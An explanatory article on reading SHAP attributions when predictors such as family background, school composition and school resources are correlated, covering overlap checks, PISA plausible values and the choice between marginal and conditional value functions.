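# Interpreting SHAP values for correlated predictors in education and socioeconomic models

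## What SHAP values are, and why school data make them hard to read

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for dividing a statistical model's prediction among its input variables. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based it on the Shapley value, a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951 for sharing a joint gain among the people who produced it. Analysts mostly use SHAP on models too complicated to read directly, such as ensembles of hundreds of decision trees. Education researchers usually use it to rank the variables associated with student achievement.

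Suppose an analyst in an education ministry has a model that predicts students' science scores from a few dozen variables, and a bar chart that ranks the variables by the size of their SHAP values. School composition, the average family background of a school's students, comes first. The student's own family background (parents' education and occupation, home possessions) comes second. School resources, such as spending, staffing and equipment, are near the bottom. The minister's office asks whether this means that money for schools makes little difference. The chart cannot answer this because of how SHAP values are calculated.

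### From a prediction to its shares

A fitted model is a formula, or a long set of rules, that predicts a student's score from input variables, called predictors. SHAP explains the difference between the model's prediction for one student and its average prediction over a set of students. If the average is 480 points and the prediction for one student is 440, SHAP divides the difference of −40 points among the predictors. Each predictor's share is its SHAP value, which can be positive or negative and is in the same units as the score.

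Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain the sharing rule with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. Anyone who knew the profit for every possible set of employees could credit each person with the average rise in profit when that person joins a group. SHAP puts predictors in the place of employees and the prediction in the place of profit. It therefore needs a value function, written *v*(*S*): a rule for what the model predicts when only the predictors in the set *S* are known. The SHAP value of predictor *i* is then

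$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where *D* is the full set of predictors and |*D*| is how many there are. The square bracket holds the gain from adding *i* to the predictors already in *S*. The fraction in front only counts orders of arrival. Imagine the predictors entering a room one at a time in random order: the fraction is the probability that *i* walks in and finds exactly the members of *S* there. So the SHAP value is the average gain from adding a predictor, over all the orders in which the predictors could arrive.

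### A case worked by hand

An invented model with three predictors is small enough to do on paper. Let *F* be family background, *C* school composition and *R* school resources, each scaled so that the population average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. Suppose, for now, that the three are independent, so that knowing one gives no clue to the others. The model is

predicted score = 480 + 20*F* + 30*C* + 4*R* − 6*CR*

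The last term makes resources count for more where the intake is poorer. The student has a family background one unit below average (*F* = −1) and attends a school with a poorer intake (*C* = −1) and better resources (*R* = 1) than most. The prediction is 480 − 20 − 30 + 4 + 6 = 440, compared with an average prediction of 480.

Because the predictors are independent and the formula is this simple, we can compute the value function by setting every unknown predictor to its average of 0. The value is 480 when no predictors are known. It is 460 with family background alone, 450 with composition alone, and 484 with resources alone. It is 430 with family background and composition, 464 with family background and resources, 460 with composition and resources, and 440 with all three. Each row below adds the predictors in a different order and shows how much each one changes the value.

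| Order of arrival | Family background | School composition | School resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| *F*, *C*, *R* | −20 | −30 | +10 |
| *F*, *R*, *C* | −20 | −24 | +4 |
| *C*, *F*, *R* | −20 | −30 | +10 |
| *C*, *R*, *F* | −20 | −30 | +10 |
| *R*, *F*, *C* | −20 | −24 | +4 |
| *R*, *C*, *F* | −20 | −24 | +4 |
| **Average (SHAP value)** | **−20** | **−27** | **+7** |

The three values add up to the full gap of −40. Family background contributes the same amount in every row because its term in the formula doesn't involve the other predictors. Lundberg and Lee show that in a linear model with independent predictors, a predictor's SHAP value is its coefficient times its distance from the average, here 20 × (−1) for family background. Resources account for 4 points of the gap when added before composition and 10 when added after it. Averaging gives each of the two predictors 3 of the 6 points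 they produce jointly.

Three predictors make only eight possible sets. Thirty make more than a billion, so software has to use shortcuts or sampling.

### What the properties guarantee, and for what

Much of the method's appeal comes from a few properties of the Shapley value. The shares add up to exactly the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. A predictor that never changes the prediction, whichever other predictors are present, gets a share of zero. Two predictors that make the same difference to every group of other predictors get equal shares. Lundberg and Lee add a consistency requirement that if a model changes so that a predictor's contribution grows or stays the same whatever else is present, its share must not fall. They prove that, among methods that split a prediction into a sum of shares, only the Shapley formula is consistent and gives shares that add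 up exactly.

These guarantees concern the value function, *v*. Chen and colleagues stress that somebody has to define a game from a model, because a fitted model normally needs all its inputs at once and has no built-in way to make a prediction for a student whose family background is missing. The analyst or the software must choose how to handle missing inputs. Under every choice, the shares add up and equal players get equal shares, but "a player who changes nothing" means one who does not change *v*, and a predictor can change *v* even if the model does not use it. Chen and colleagues cite a mortality model that did not use body mass index. One common value function still gave body mass index high importance, because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model did use.

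The two value functions in common use are the marginal one, which fills in unknown predictors from the whole population, and the conditional one, which fills them in from cases that match the known predictors. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with a conditional expectation but, because that is hard to compute, approximated it by assuming independence. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call the value function often the most consequential choice in this kind of analysis, and note that the two versions agree only when the predictors are independent. In the small model, composition alone gave 450 because the calculation treated a student at a poorer-intake school as average in every other respect. If such students in fact have family backgrounds half a unit below average, the conditional function gives 440, and the 10-point difference due to family background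 is counted when composition is added.

### From one student to a ranking

A SHAP value belongs to one predictor and one student. To rank predictors, analysts compute the values for many students, drop the signs and average:

$$\text{mean absolute SHAP value of } j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \bigl|\phi_j^{(k)}\bigr|$$

where *k* runs over the *n* students. Dropping the signs matters, since gains for some students would otherwise cancel losses for others and leave most predictors close to zero. If the predictors in the invented model follow bell curves, the mean absolute SHAP values come to about 24 points for school composition, 16 for family background and 3 for school resources. That is the order on the ministry analyst's chart.

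The same model raises its prediction by 4 points for each unit of resources in a school with an average intake, and by 16 points in a school whose intake is two units below average. The bar for resources is short because the ranking averages over all schools, and most are much less poor than that. The bar's length also depends on how much the predictor varies, so halving the spread of resources between schools would halve the bar even if the model stayed the same. Staffing will therefore tend to rank near the bottom of such a chart in a country where every school has similar staffing, however strongly the model's predictions depend on it.

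A beeswarm plot shows more detail. It has one row for each predictor, usually in order of mean absolute SHAP value, and each row has one dot per student. A dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value, its colour shows whether the student's value on that predictor is high or low, and dots pile up where many students have similar SHAP values. In the row for school resources, high-resource dots would lie mostly to the right of zero, and dots of the same colour would spread out sideways because the credit for resources also depends on the school's intake. All students in a school have the same values for composition and resources, so a row of ten thousand dots for either predictor may represent only a few hundred schools.

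### Why family background, composition and resources move together

The worked case assumed independent predictors, but predictors in school data are far from independent, partly because school composition is an average of family background. Across students, the correlation between the two equals the square root of the share of variance in family background that lies between schools. If a quarter of the variance lies between schools, the correlation is 0.5.

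The size of that share depends on how families end up at particular schools. Where schools admit children from the surrounding streets, house prices sort students by what their families can afford. School choice can weaken this sorting, or strengthen it where better-off parents make more use of the choice. Fees and selective admission sort students further. The newspaper Ara reports in *PISA in Spain* that students at private schools in Spain outscore those at public schools, and attributes the gap to their environment.

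PISA, the test of 15-year-olds run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), covered more than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies in 2025. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* reports that 31% of the variation in science scores is between schools, on average across OECD countries. The share is below 10% in Iceland, Finland and Norway and at least 50% in ten countries, including Germany, Hungary and the Netherlands. It measures how students are sorted between schools by attainment, which is related to social sorting but not the same. One more unit on PISA's index of economic, social and cultural status is associated with 36 more points in science, nearly twice what a student of that age typically learns in a year, and the index accounts for 12% of the variation in scores within countries.

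Funding rules also tie resources to intake, but the direction varies. Where schools depend on local taxes, prosperous districts have more to spend. Formulas that pay extra for disadvantaged students have the opposite effect, and the foreword to the OECD's 2025 results recommends matching resources to need, especially for disadvantaged students and schools. Under such a formula, the schools with the most money per student teach the poorest students, so a model may well associate higher spending with lower scores. Pooling countries with both kinds of funding blends the two patterns.

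Money also differs from the resources a school has. The OECD's *Student school life and beyond* finds that principals of disadvantaged schools report more shortages of digital resources, and Education International, the global federation of teachers' unions, points to the same pattern for staff shortages in most PISA countries. Both findings rest on principals' judgements, and what a principal considers a shortage may depend on what the school is used to.

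### Three questions behind one chart

The PISA figures on digital resources help separate three questions that a SHAP ranking tends to mix up. Across OECD countries, students score 13 points lower in science on average if their principals say that a lack of digital resources hinders teaching. Once the OECD accounts for socio-economic status, the difference shrinks to 2 points, and the number of education systems with a significant negative association falls from 37 to 13.

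*How much does knowing a variable help to predict the outcome?* When nothing else is known about a student, a shortage of digital resources predicts a score 13 points lower. This association reflects how characteristics cluster in the population, and it holds whether or not a model includes the variable.

A model that already includes family background and school composition may hardly respond to the shortage variable, because that variable has little to add. This describes only that fitted model, since another could predict just as well while relying more on the shortage variable and less on composition. According to Chen and colleagues, the two common value functions suit different aims. Marginal SHAP values describe the model's functional form, and conditional ones describe the information that predictors carry, including what they carry about each other. If a chart does not name its value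 function, readers cannot be sure which of these it shows.

The minister's office wanted to know what would happen to the outcome if someone changed the variable, and neither the 13 points nor the 2 points measures that. Equipping the schools that report shortages might raise scores by more than either figure, or by nothing. Sarpong and Commey observe that attributions are causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which studies rarely state and the data even more rarely satisfy. The top bar in the analyst's chart is no easier to act on than the one near the bottom, because a ministry cannot raise the average family background of one school's intake without moving students, which also changes another school's intake.

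## Checking which predictors overlap before fitting a model

The ministry's analyst can measure how much family background, school composition and school resources overlap before fitting any model. The overlap is harder to notice afterwards, because a model can predict well and produce a clean SHAP chart even when its predictors overlap heavily. The more laborious checks catch overlap that the quicker ones miss.

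### Correlations and variance inflation

A correlation matrix lists the correlation between every pair of predictors. The matrix for school-level variables needs to be computed from data with one row per school, because thousands of students share a few hundred values. Each country also needs its own matrix. A pooled matrix mixes the sorting of families within countries with differences in wealth between countries, and spending can rise with family background across countries while falling with it within each one.

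Now suppose the predictors in the invented model (480 + 20*F* + 30*C* + 4*R* − 6*CR*) are correlated. *F* and *C* correlate at 0.5, and *C* and *R* correlate at −0.4 because a funding formula favours schools with poorer intakes. All students in a school share the same resources, so family background (*F*) can relate to resources (*R*) only through the school's average (*C*). The correlation between *F* and *R* must therefore be 0.5 × −0.4 = −0.2.

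Correlations between pairs can miss overlap that is spread over several variables. The variance inflation factor (VIF) is meant to catch it:

$$\text{VIF}_j = \frac{1}{1 - R_j^2}$$

Here $R_j^2$ is the share of the variance in predictor *j* that a linear regression on all the other predictors explains. A VIF of 1 means no linear overlap. In a linear regression, a VIF of 9 means overlap has multiplied the variance of the coefficient by nine and its standard error by three. Analysts often treat a VIF of 5 or 10 as a warning level, though this is only a convention. In the invented case, the other two predictors explain 25% of the variance in family background, which gives a VIF of 1.33. The VIFs for composition and resources are 1.52 and 1.19.

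All three predictors would pass any usual VIF threshold. Yet if the analyst leaves out composition, the best linear fit to the same scores has a coefficient of about 33 on family background instead of 20, and about −5 on resources instead of +4. The resources coefficient turns negative because better resources now partly indicate a poorer intake. VIF measures how precisely a regression can estimate a coefficient, and precision is rarely the main worry with many thousands of students. Even a modest correlation is enough to move credit from one predictor to another.

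### Variables built out of one another

Some PISA variables overlap because one is calculated from the others. According to the OECD's *PISA 2022 Results (Volume I)*, the index of economic, social and cultural status (ESCS) combines parents' highest education in years, their highest occupational status (HISEI) and home possessions (HOMEPOS). The OECD standardises the three parts and weights them equally. If a student is missing one part, the OECD predicts it from the other two and adds a random component, so that student's ESCS depends only on the two known parts and some noise.

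Models often include ESCS along with its parts. If the parts correlate at 0.5 with one another, ESCS correlates at 0.82 with each of them. Its VIF is 3 if the model also contains one of the parts, 9 with two, and infinite with all three, because together they determine it completely. With all three, linear regression software will drop a variable or stop with an error, but a tree ensemble still runs. At each branch it uses whichever of the four variables splits the students best, so the SHAP attribution for family background is divided among four bars, in proportions that can change with the random seed.

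The linear check can understate overlap, as parental occupation shows. HISEI is the higher of the mother's and the father's occupational scores, which are also in the data files. If those two scores are normally distributed and correlate at 0.4, a linear regression on them explains 87% of the variance in HISEI, a VIF of about 7. But the two scores determine HISEI exactly. A better check is to train the kind of model planned for the outcome to predict each predictor from all the others, and to record its *R*² on students outside the training data. For HISEI, a tree ensemble would have an *R*² close to 1. A predictor with an *R*² that high adds almost no information to the others, whatever its VIF.

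Questionnaire scales overlap with their own items in the same way. HOMEPOS summarises answers to questions about household items, including the number of books, so a model with ESCS, HOMEPOS and one of these questions counts that question three times. In *Recurrent and system-specific model-attribution patterns in PISA 2022 science performance* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2026), three of the four variables that held up best across nine education systems are ESCS, HOMEPOS and a question used to calculate HOMEPOS.

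School composition is usually the average ESCS of the school's sampled students, including the student's own value. With 42 students per school, including that value would by itself produce a correlation of about 0.15 between student and school ESCS, even in a country that did not sort families between schools. Where a quarter of the variance in ESCS lies between schools, it raises the correlation only from 0.50 to 0.52. Leaving the student out of the average removes this small increase but not the rest of the correlation, which comes from sorting.

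With dozens of predictors, hierarchical clustering helps find blocks of correlated variables. The analyst converts each correlation into a distance (one minus its absolute value), then repeatedly joins the two closest variables or groups, using the average distance between their members. Suppose composition correlates at 0.5 with ESCS and 0.4 with each of its parts. The four family variables then form one group by a distance of 0.39, composition joins them at about 0.58, and resources come last. Cutting the tree at 0.45 gives a family background block without composition, while cutting it at 0.6 puts composition inside the block. The right cut can't be determined statistically, because it depends on whether the study treats a school's intake as a fact about families or about schools.

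### What the test scores already contain

The outcome needs inspecting as well. Each PISA student answers only a small part of the question pool, which is too little for a precise individual score. The OECD therefore publishes ten "plausible values" per student in each subject. These are random draws from a range of proficiencies that fits what it knows about the student, including the student's questionnaire answers. The OECD's *PISA 2022 Technical Report* (2023) and Jewsbury, Jia and Gonzalez (2024), in *Considerations for the use of plausible values in large-scale assessments*, describe the same sequence:

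1. From all the test answers, the OECD estimates how difficult each question is and how sharply it separates stronger from weaker students.
2. For each country, it condenses the background questionnaire into a smaller set of summary variables and estimates how proficiency depends on them. In surveys of this kind the summaries usually keep 80 to 90% of the variance in the questionnaire.
3. For each student, it combines the proficiency that the questionnaire predicts with the evidence from the student's own test answers.
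4. It draws ten values at random from the resulting distribution.

Suppose a student's test answers alone give an estimate of 500 points, with a standard error of 60, while the questionnaire predicts 440, with a standard deviation of 80. Weighting each estimate by its precision gives 64% of the weight to the test answers and 36% to the questionnaire. The draws for this student then centre on 478, with a standard deviation of 48. For a second student with identical test answers but a questionnaire prediction of 540, the draws centre on 514.

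Jewsbury and colleagues argue that it is not circular to use students' background in producing scores and then find that background predicts those scores. The regression estimates the link between background and proficiency from the students' test answers, so an analyst who later finds the same link has recovered an estimate that came from data. Leaving the questionnaire out would make such links look too weak. This argument is convincing for population averages and regression coefficients.

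A machine-learning study usually also claims that its model predicts well for students left out of the training data. The OECD drew those students' scores using their questionnaire answers and a regression fitted to the whole national sample. High accuracy on these students therefore comes partly from reconstructing the OECD's scoring model. For this reason, Liu and colleagues present their models as descriptions of association.

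Variables left out of the scoring regression have the opposite problem, because the plausible values understate their relationship with achievement. In the example above, test answers have 64% of the weight. If an omitted variable is unrelated to the rest of the questionnaire and its true association with achievement is a 10-point difference, the plausible values will show about 6 points. Jewsbury and colleagues add that the loss is smaller when the included variables already cover part of the relationship or the test is more reliable. Interactions missing from the regression shrink in the same way, which matters because interactions are a main reason for using tree ensembles. Spending figures that an analyst merges in from a ministry's own records were almost certainly not in the regression, so the scoring may partly explain the short bar for resources. Analysts can check this in each cycle's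 technical report, though the OECD still listed the 2025 report as forthcoming when that cycle's results came out.

The safe approach is to run the whole analysis once for each plausible value, compute the mean absolute SHAP values each time, and then average the ten results. Averaging the plausible values first and fitting one model is quicker, but it understates the spread of proficiency and hides the uncertainty. If two predictors swap ranks from one plausible value to the next, the data do not determine their order. If achievement in another subject is a predictor, its first plausible value should be paired with the first plausible value of the outcome, because the OECD draws the subjects jointly. The OECD also warns against using plausible values to draw conclusions about individuals, so a SHAP breakdown for one PISA student can illustrate how a model works but should not be read as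 a diagnosis of that student.

### Schools, weights and missing answers

PISA samples schools first and then students within them, normally 42 from each of at least 150 schools. If the analyst puts a random 80% of students into the training set, a student in the test set will have about 33 schoolmates in training. They all share the same values for school composition, staffing and spending, and that combination can identify the school. A tree ensemble can then learn to predict the school's average score from the combination, including the effects of unmeasured school characteristics. Test accuracy then overstates accuracy on new schools, and SHAP attributes the school's average to the variables that happen to identify it.

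Keeping all students of a school on the same side of the split prevents the inflated accuracy that comes from identifying schools. If the analyst also uses whole schools to decide when to stop training, models that depend on identifying schools will score badly and won't be selected. The check that predicts each predictor from the others needs the same precaution, or staffing will look perfectly predictable from composition and spending. Splitting by school makes the test noisier because a fifth of 150 schools is only 30. Results vary from split to split, so the analyst has to repeat the split many times.

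A sampling weight is the number of students in the population that one sampled student represents. Some countries deliberately sample more students from certain regions or language minorities. If a region has 5% of a country's students but 20% of the sample, it has four times its proper influence on an unweighted mean absolute SHAP value. Analysts should use the weights when fitting the model, averaging SHAP values, and choosing the background sample, which is the set of cases SHAP uses to fill in unknown predictors. In a pooled analysis, weighting lets populous countries dominate the results unless the analyst rescales the weights to the same total in each country. Weighting cannot fully correct for non-response. The Scottish Government's *Programme for International Student Assessment 2025* notes that adjustment reduces the risk of bias, but that schools and pupils who took part may still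 differ systematically from those who did not.

The effect of missing answers on overlap depends on how the software treats them. LightGBM, a widely used program for building tree ensembles, sends students without an answer down one of the two branches at each split. The model can then use the fact that an answer is missing, so the SHAP value for a question about home possessions may partly reflect that weaker readers skipped it. Filling gaps with answers from similar students avoids this but adds overlap, since every filled-in value depends on the other predictors. Filling them with the median weakens correlations instead. The overlap checks are worth running both before and after filling the gaps.

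### When a country never asked the question

In *Cross-economy stability of predictor rankings for adolescent school belonging and mathematics anxiety*, Liao, Peng and Li (2026) used PISA 2022 data to model students' sense of belonging at school (561,339 students in 78 countries and economies) and their anxiety about mathematics (475,792 students in 76). They started from 73 predictors, fitted a separate LightGBM model for each economy and outcome, and ranked the predictors by mean absolute SHAP value. Feeling safe at school ranked first for belonging in 56 of the 78 economies, and confidence in formal and applied mathematics ranked first for anxiety in 39 of the 76. The models typically explained a little under a quarter of the variance.

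The researchers compared rankings between economies with low, middle and high scores on a national index of individualism, focusing on 12 pairs of an outcome and a predictor. Initially, stress resistance seemed to matter more in individualistic economies for both outcomes, and assertiveness seemed to matter more there for belonging. But many of the less individualistic economies had no usable data on these traits. A tree model cannot split on an empty column, so the predictor's SHAP value is zero and it falls to the bottom of the ranking.

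Liao and colleagues therefore added a test of availability. They counted a predictor as usable in an economy if it had values for at least 500 students and for at least half of the students with a valid outcome. A comparison required the predictor to be usable in at least half of the economies in each of the three groups. Eight pairs passed, with coverage between 83% and 100% in every group, and four failed.

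| Outcome and predictor | Economies with usable data (low / middle / high individualism) | Average percentile rank where usable (low / middle / high) |
|---|---|---|
| Belonging, stress resistance | 8% / 75% / 83% | 81 / 92 / 92 |
| Belonging, assertiveness | 12% / 83% / 83% | 92 / 93 / 92 |
| Belonging, cooperation | 20% / 63% / 75% | 95 / 98 / 96 |
| Mathematics anxiety, stress resistance | 9% / 75% / 83% | 99 / 98 / 98 |

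Among economies that had the data, these predictors ranked high in all three groups, so the apparent cultural difference may only reflect which economies collected the answers. The researchers devised the test after seeing their first rankings and call it exploratory, but coverage of 8 to 20% in one group would fall below almost any sensible threshold.

The eight stable results also held after refitting with sampling weights, with other random seeds and with each of the ten plausible values for achievement. The 73 predictors include overlapping measures of family background (ESCS, HISEI, HOMEPOS, both parents' separate occupational scores and their education), so the credit for family background is split among at least six variables. None of the 12 pairs involves family background, and the main findings do not depend on it. But a reader who used the ranking of ESCS to judge how much family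 background matters for belonging would probably underestimate its importance.

### What to drop, merge or keep

Exact duplicates should be removed before fitting. A model can contain ESCS or its parts, HISEI or the two parents' scores, and a scale or its items, but not both members of any pair. Using ESCS alone gives family background a single bar to compare with school composition. However, ESCS weights education, occupation and possessions equally in every country, and the chart cannot show which of them the model relies on. Using the parts shows that detail but splits family background into three shorter bars, each of which may rank below composition even if together they exceed it. Group attribution, which credits a block of related predictors as one unit, lets the analyst keep the parts and still compare blocks, but someone must first decide which predictors belong in each block.

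Merging predictors works well when they are noisy measures of the same thing, such as a principal's answers to a series of questions about equipment, because an average is steadier than any single answer. But the average also hides whether only one item matters, which a ministry deciding between laptops and laboratories needs to know. Merging staffing with equipment would probably lose too much information.

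School composition and family background should both stay in the model, even though they correlate. In the invented case, dropping composition moved about 13 points of its coefficient to family background and made the coefficient on resources negative. However, when both are kept, the division of credit between them depends on the value function. The analyst should print their correlation next to the chart, along with how well the other predictors explain each one.

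When a predictor has no data for some countries, the analyst has to drop either the predictor or those countries. Dropping cooperation from the comparison of belonging would remove a predictor that ranks near the top wherever it was measured. Keeping it would exclude 80% of the economies in the low-individualism group, and so remove most of the contrast that the comparison was meant to test.

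## The marginal and the conditional value function

An analyst who keeps both school composition and school resources in the model must still decide how to divide the credit for the information they share. The split depends on the value function, which gives a prediction when only some of the predictors are known. The marginal function draws the missing values from their overall distribution, while the conditional function draws them from their distribution given the known values. When predictors are correlated, the two functions can produce quite different SHAP values for the same school and the same model.

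### Overwriting a column or selecting rows

Let *f* be the fitted model and *S* the set of known predictors. The marginal value function is

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}})\bigr]$$

Here $x_S$ holds the known values for one particular school or student, $X_{\text{rest}}$ stands for the remaining predictors of a case drawn at random from the whole population, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all such draws. The conditional value function is

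$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

This is the average prediction among those members of the population whose known predictors have the values $x_S$.

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, describes both value functions as operations on a data file. Suppose the file has one row per school, and the analyst knows only that a school's resources are one standard deviation below average. For the marginal function, the analyst sets resources to −1 in every row, runs the model and averages the predictions. For the conditional function, the analyst keeps only the rows where resources are already at or near −1 and averages the predictions for those rows. The marginal function can include schools that don't exist. The conditional function avoids this problem but is harder to estimate, because there may be few matching rows.

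If the predictors are independent, schools with resources of −1 have the same mix of intakes as all the others, and both procedures give the same average. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, prove this for any model. Zero correlation is not enough, because uncorrelated predictors can still be dependent. If the poorest and the richest schools both have generous staffing, staffing may not correlate with intake at all, yet knowing a school's staffing still reveals a lot about its intake. The two functions can then differ where the model's response to intake is curved.

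The marginal function cuts the link between known and unknown predictors but keeps the links among the unknown ones, because it takes all the missing values from the same row. Some software fills in each missing value separately, which cuts those links too. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) found in an audit that working analysts rated this fully independent version the clearest, but it can get even the average prediction wrong. In the invented model from the earlier sections (480 + 20*F* + 30*C* + 4*R* − 6*CR*), the average prediction is 482.4 when composition and resources have a correlation of −0.4, while filling in each value separately gives 480.

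### Two correlated predictors, step by step

Take a linear model with two predictors, leaving out the constant, which doesn't affect SHAP values:

$$f = b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$$

Both predictors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is *r*. The average prediction is 0. There are only two orders of arrival, so the SHAP value of the first predictor is the average of its gain when it arrives first and its gain when it arrives second:

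$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\bigr]$$

Under the marginal function, an unknown predictor averages 0 whatever the other one is. So $v(\{1\}) = b_1x_1$ and $v(\{2\}) = b_2x_2$, both brackets equal $b_1x_1$, and

$$\phi_1^{\text{marginal}} = b_1x_1$$

Under the conditional function, knowing one predictor changes the expected value of the other. For normal predictors on this scale, the expected value of $X_2$ given $x_1$ is $r x_1$. Therefore

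$$v(\{1\}) = b_1x_1 + r\,b_2x_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad v(\{2\}) = b_2x_2 + r\,b_1x_2$$

The gain from $x_1$ is $b_1x_1 + r\,b_2x_1$ when it arrives first and $b_1x_1 - r\,b_1x_2$ when it arrives second. The average of these is the formula that Rozenfeld also gives:

$$\phi_1^{\text{conditional}} = b_1x_1 + \frac{r}{2}\,(b_2x_1 - b_1x_2)$$

The SHAP value of $x_2$ contains the same correction with the opposite sign, so the correction transfers credit between the predictors and the two values still add up to the prediction. The correction disappears when $r = 0$, but otherwise $x_1$ receives $\frac{r}{2}b_2x_1$ even if the model does not use it ($b_1 = 0$).

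### A model that ignores school resources

Now suppose a model's prediction rises 30 points for each standard deviation increase in school composition and doesn't depend on school resources. The correlation between composition and resources is 0.8, so schools with better-off intakes usually have more resources. Two schools are both one standard deviation below average in composition, so both have predictions 30 points below average. One is short of resources, and the other has extra funding.

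| School | Value function | SHAP value of composition | SHAP value of resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition −1, resources −1 | Marginal | −30 | 0 |
| Composition −1, resources −1 | Conditional | −18 | −12 |
| Composition −1, resources +1 | Marginal | −30 | 0 |
| Composition −1, resources +1 | Conditional | −42 | +12 |

The conditional figures average over the two orders in which the features can be added. For the school that is low on both, resources of −1 imply an expected composition of −0.8. Adding resources first therefore lowers the expected prediction by 24 points, and adding composition lowers it by the remaining 6. If composition is added first, it lowers the prediction by all 30 points, and adding resources changes nothing. For the school with extra funding, adding resources of +1 first raises the expected prediction by 24 points, and adding composition then lowers it by 54,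 to −30.

An analyst learns from the marginal values, −30 and 0, that the model would make the same prediction for either school whatever its resources. The first school's conditional values are −18 and −12 because its poor resources alone would lead one to expect a low prediction. The second school's are −42 and +12 because its resources suggest a better-off intake than it really has. The +12 doesn't mean that the extra funding helped, since the model has no term for funding.

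With a correlation of 0.8, such a school is very unusual, since only about one in 740 schools with a composition of −1 has resources of +1 or more. It would be common in a country whose funding formula favours poor intakes. If the correlation were −0.8, the same school would have conditional values of −18 for composition and −12 for resources. The extra money would appear to lower the prediction, although the model and the school are the same.

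These transfers also appear in the ranking. The mean absolute marginal SHAP values across all schools are 24 points for composition and 0 for resources, while the conditional values are about 17 and 10. A reader of the conditional chart might well conclude that the model depends considerably on resources.

The ministry's invented model does use resources, and for that model the choice of value function changes the sign of a SHAP value. The correlations are those from the overlap check: 0.5 between family background and composition, −0.4 between composition and resources, and −0.2 between family background and resources. The student from the worked case (family background −1, composition −1, resources +1) has a prediction of 440, which is now 42.4 points below the average.

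| Value function | Family background | School composition | School resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | −20.0 | −28.2 | +5.8 |
| Conditional | −20.5 | −20.6 | −1.4 |

Each extra unit of resources raises this student's prediction by 10 points, but the conditional value for resources is slightly negative because better-resourced schools in this country tend to have poorer intakes. Composition also loses its 8-point lead over family background, because each is now credited with the information it carries about the other.

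### The case for the marginal function

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the marginal function is right in principle, not just a convenient approximation to the conditional one. They distinguish observing a value from setting it. An analyst who selects schools with poor resources also selects schools with poor intakes, so part of the drop in the average prediction comes from the intakes. To measure how the resources input affects the prediction, the analyst has to change that input and leave the others as they were, which the marginal function does by overwriting the resources column.

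Their simplest example has two yes/no predictors, coded 0 and 1, that always have the same value, and a model that returns the first one. The average prediction is ½. For a case where both are 1, the conditional function credits each predictor with ¼, although the model never uses the second. Sundararajan and Najmi formally require that a predictor the model does not use get zero credit, and they call this requirement Dummy. The marginal function always meets it, but the conditional function can fail it because a predictor that the model does not use can still change the value function.

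They checked this on records of 442 diabetes patients with ten predictors. A linear model fitted with the Lasso, a method that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero, used three of the ten. The other seven still received non-zero conditional credit. Some of that credit may be noise, because matching patients are hard to find in such a small dataset. But the failure can occur without noise, as another of their examples shows. The model is 100*x* + *y*, and the combinations (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally likely. When *x* is 1, raising *y* from 0 to 1 raises the prediction by one point, yet the conditional credit for *y* drops from about +16 to about −8. A reader would take this to mean that *y* lowers the prediction.

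Conditional values also depend on which predictors the analyst lists. In the school example, composition gets −30 when it is listed alone and −18 when the analyst also lists resources, which the model does not use. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) reports the same effect in health survey data on 25,535 people. Its mortality model used four predictors, and adding body mass index to the list but not to the model reduced the relative importance of the other predictors. Adding an unused variable to the list does not change the marginal values of the other predictors, and the unused variable itself gets zero.

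Janzing and colleagues also generated linear models with known coefficients and measured how far each kind of SHAP value fell from the coefficient times the predictor's distance from its average. The marginal values came closer, both on simulated data and on smartphone recordings of human movement. But for a linear model, the coefficient times the distance is the marginal SHAP value, so using it as the benchmark assumes the point in dispute. The case for marginal values therefore rests on the argument about setting and observing rather than on these tests.

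Rozenfeld attacks the conditional function more directly. With two predictors, its SHAP values equal the average of those from two causal accounts, one in which the first predictor influences the second and one in which the second influences the first. In the school example, they would average an account in which poor intakes lead to poor resources with one in which poor resources lead to poor intakes. Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional function treats correlation as causation and that analysts should avoid it. The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion follows only if the analyst wants a causal reading. An analyst can say that poorly resourced schools tend to have poorer intakes, and so lower predictions, without taking a view on why.

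### The case for the conditional function

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) points out that overwriting one column of the data file combines values from different cases, so the model has to predict for combinations that may not occur in its training data. In the school example, half of the resource levels that the marginal function pairs with a composition of −1 are above average, while only about 9% of real schools with that composition have above-average resources. The model's predictions for unrealistic combinations may be arbitrary, and the marginal function includes them in its average.

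The stronger argument for the conditional function is that it gives the same SHAP values to models that make the same predictions. Suppose that composition and resources were perfectly correlated and equal in every school. The formulas 30*C* and 15*C* + 15*R* would then give identical predictions for every school that exists. For a school at −1 on both, the marginal function gives *C* and *R* values of −30 and 0 with the first formula and −15 and −15 with the second. The conditional function gives −15 and −15 with both. Frye and colleagues prove that any two models that agree on all the cases that occur in the data have the same conditional SHAP values, while their marginal ones can differ.

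Researchers trained a neural network on US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The original and altered networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of people. The marginal credit for sex fell to zero in the altered network, while the conditional credit remained similar. An organisation could therefore use marginal SHAP values to make a model look as if sex played no part in its predictions, when the model had only shifted its dependence to variables correlated with sex.

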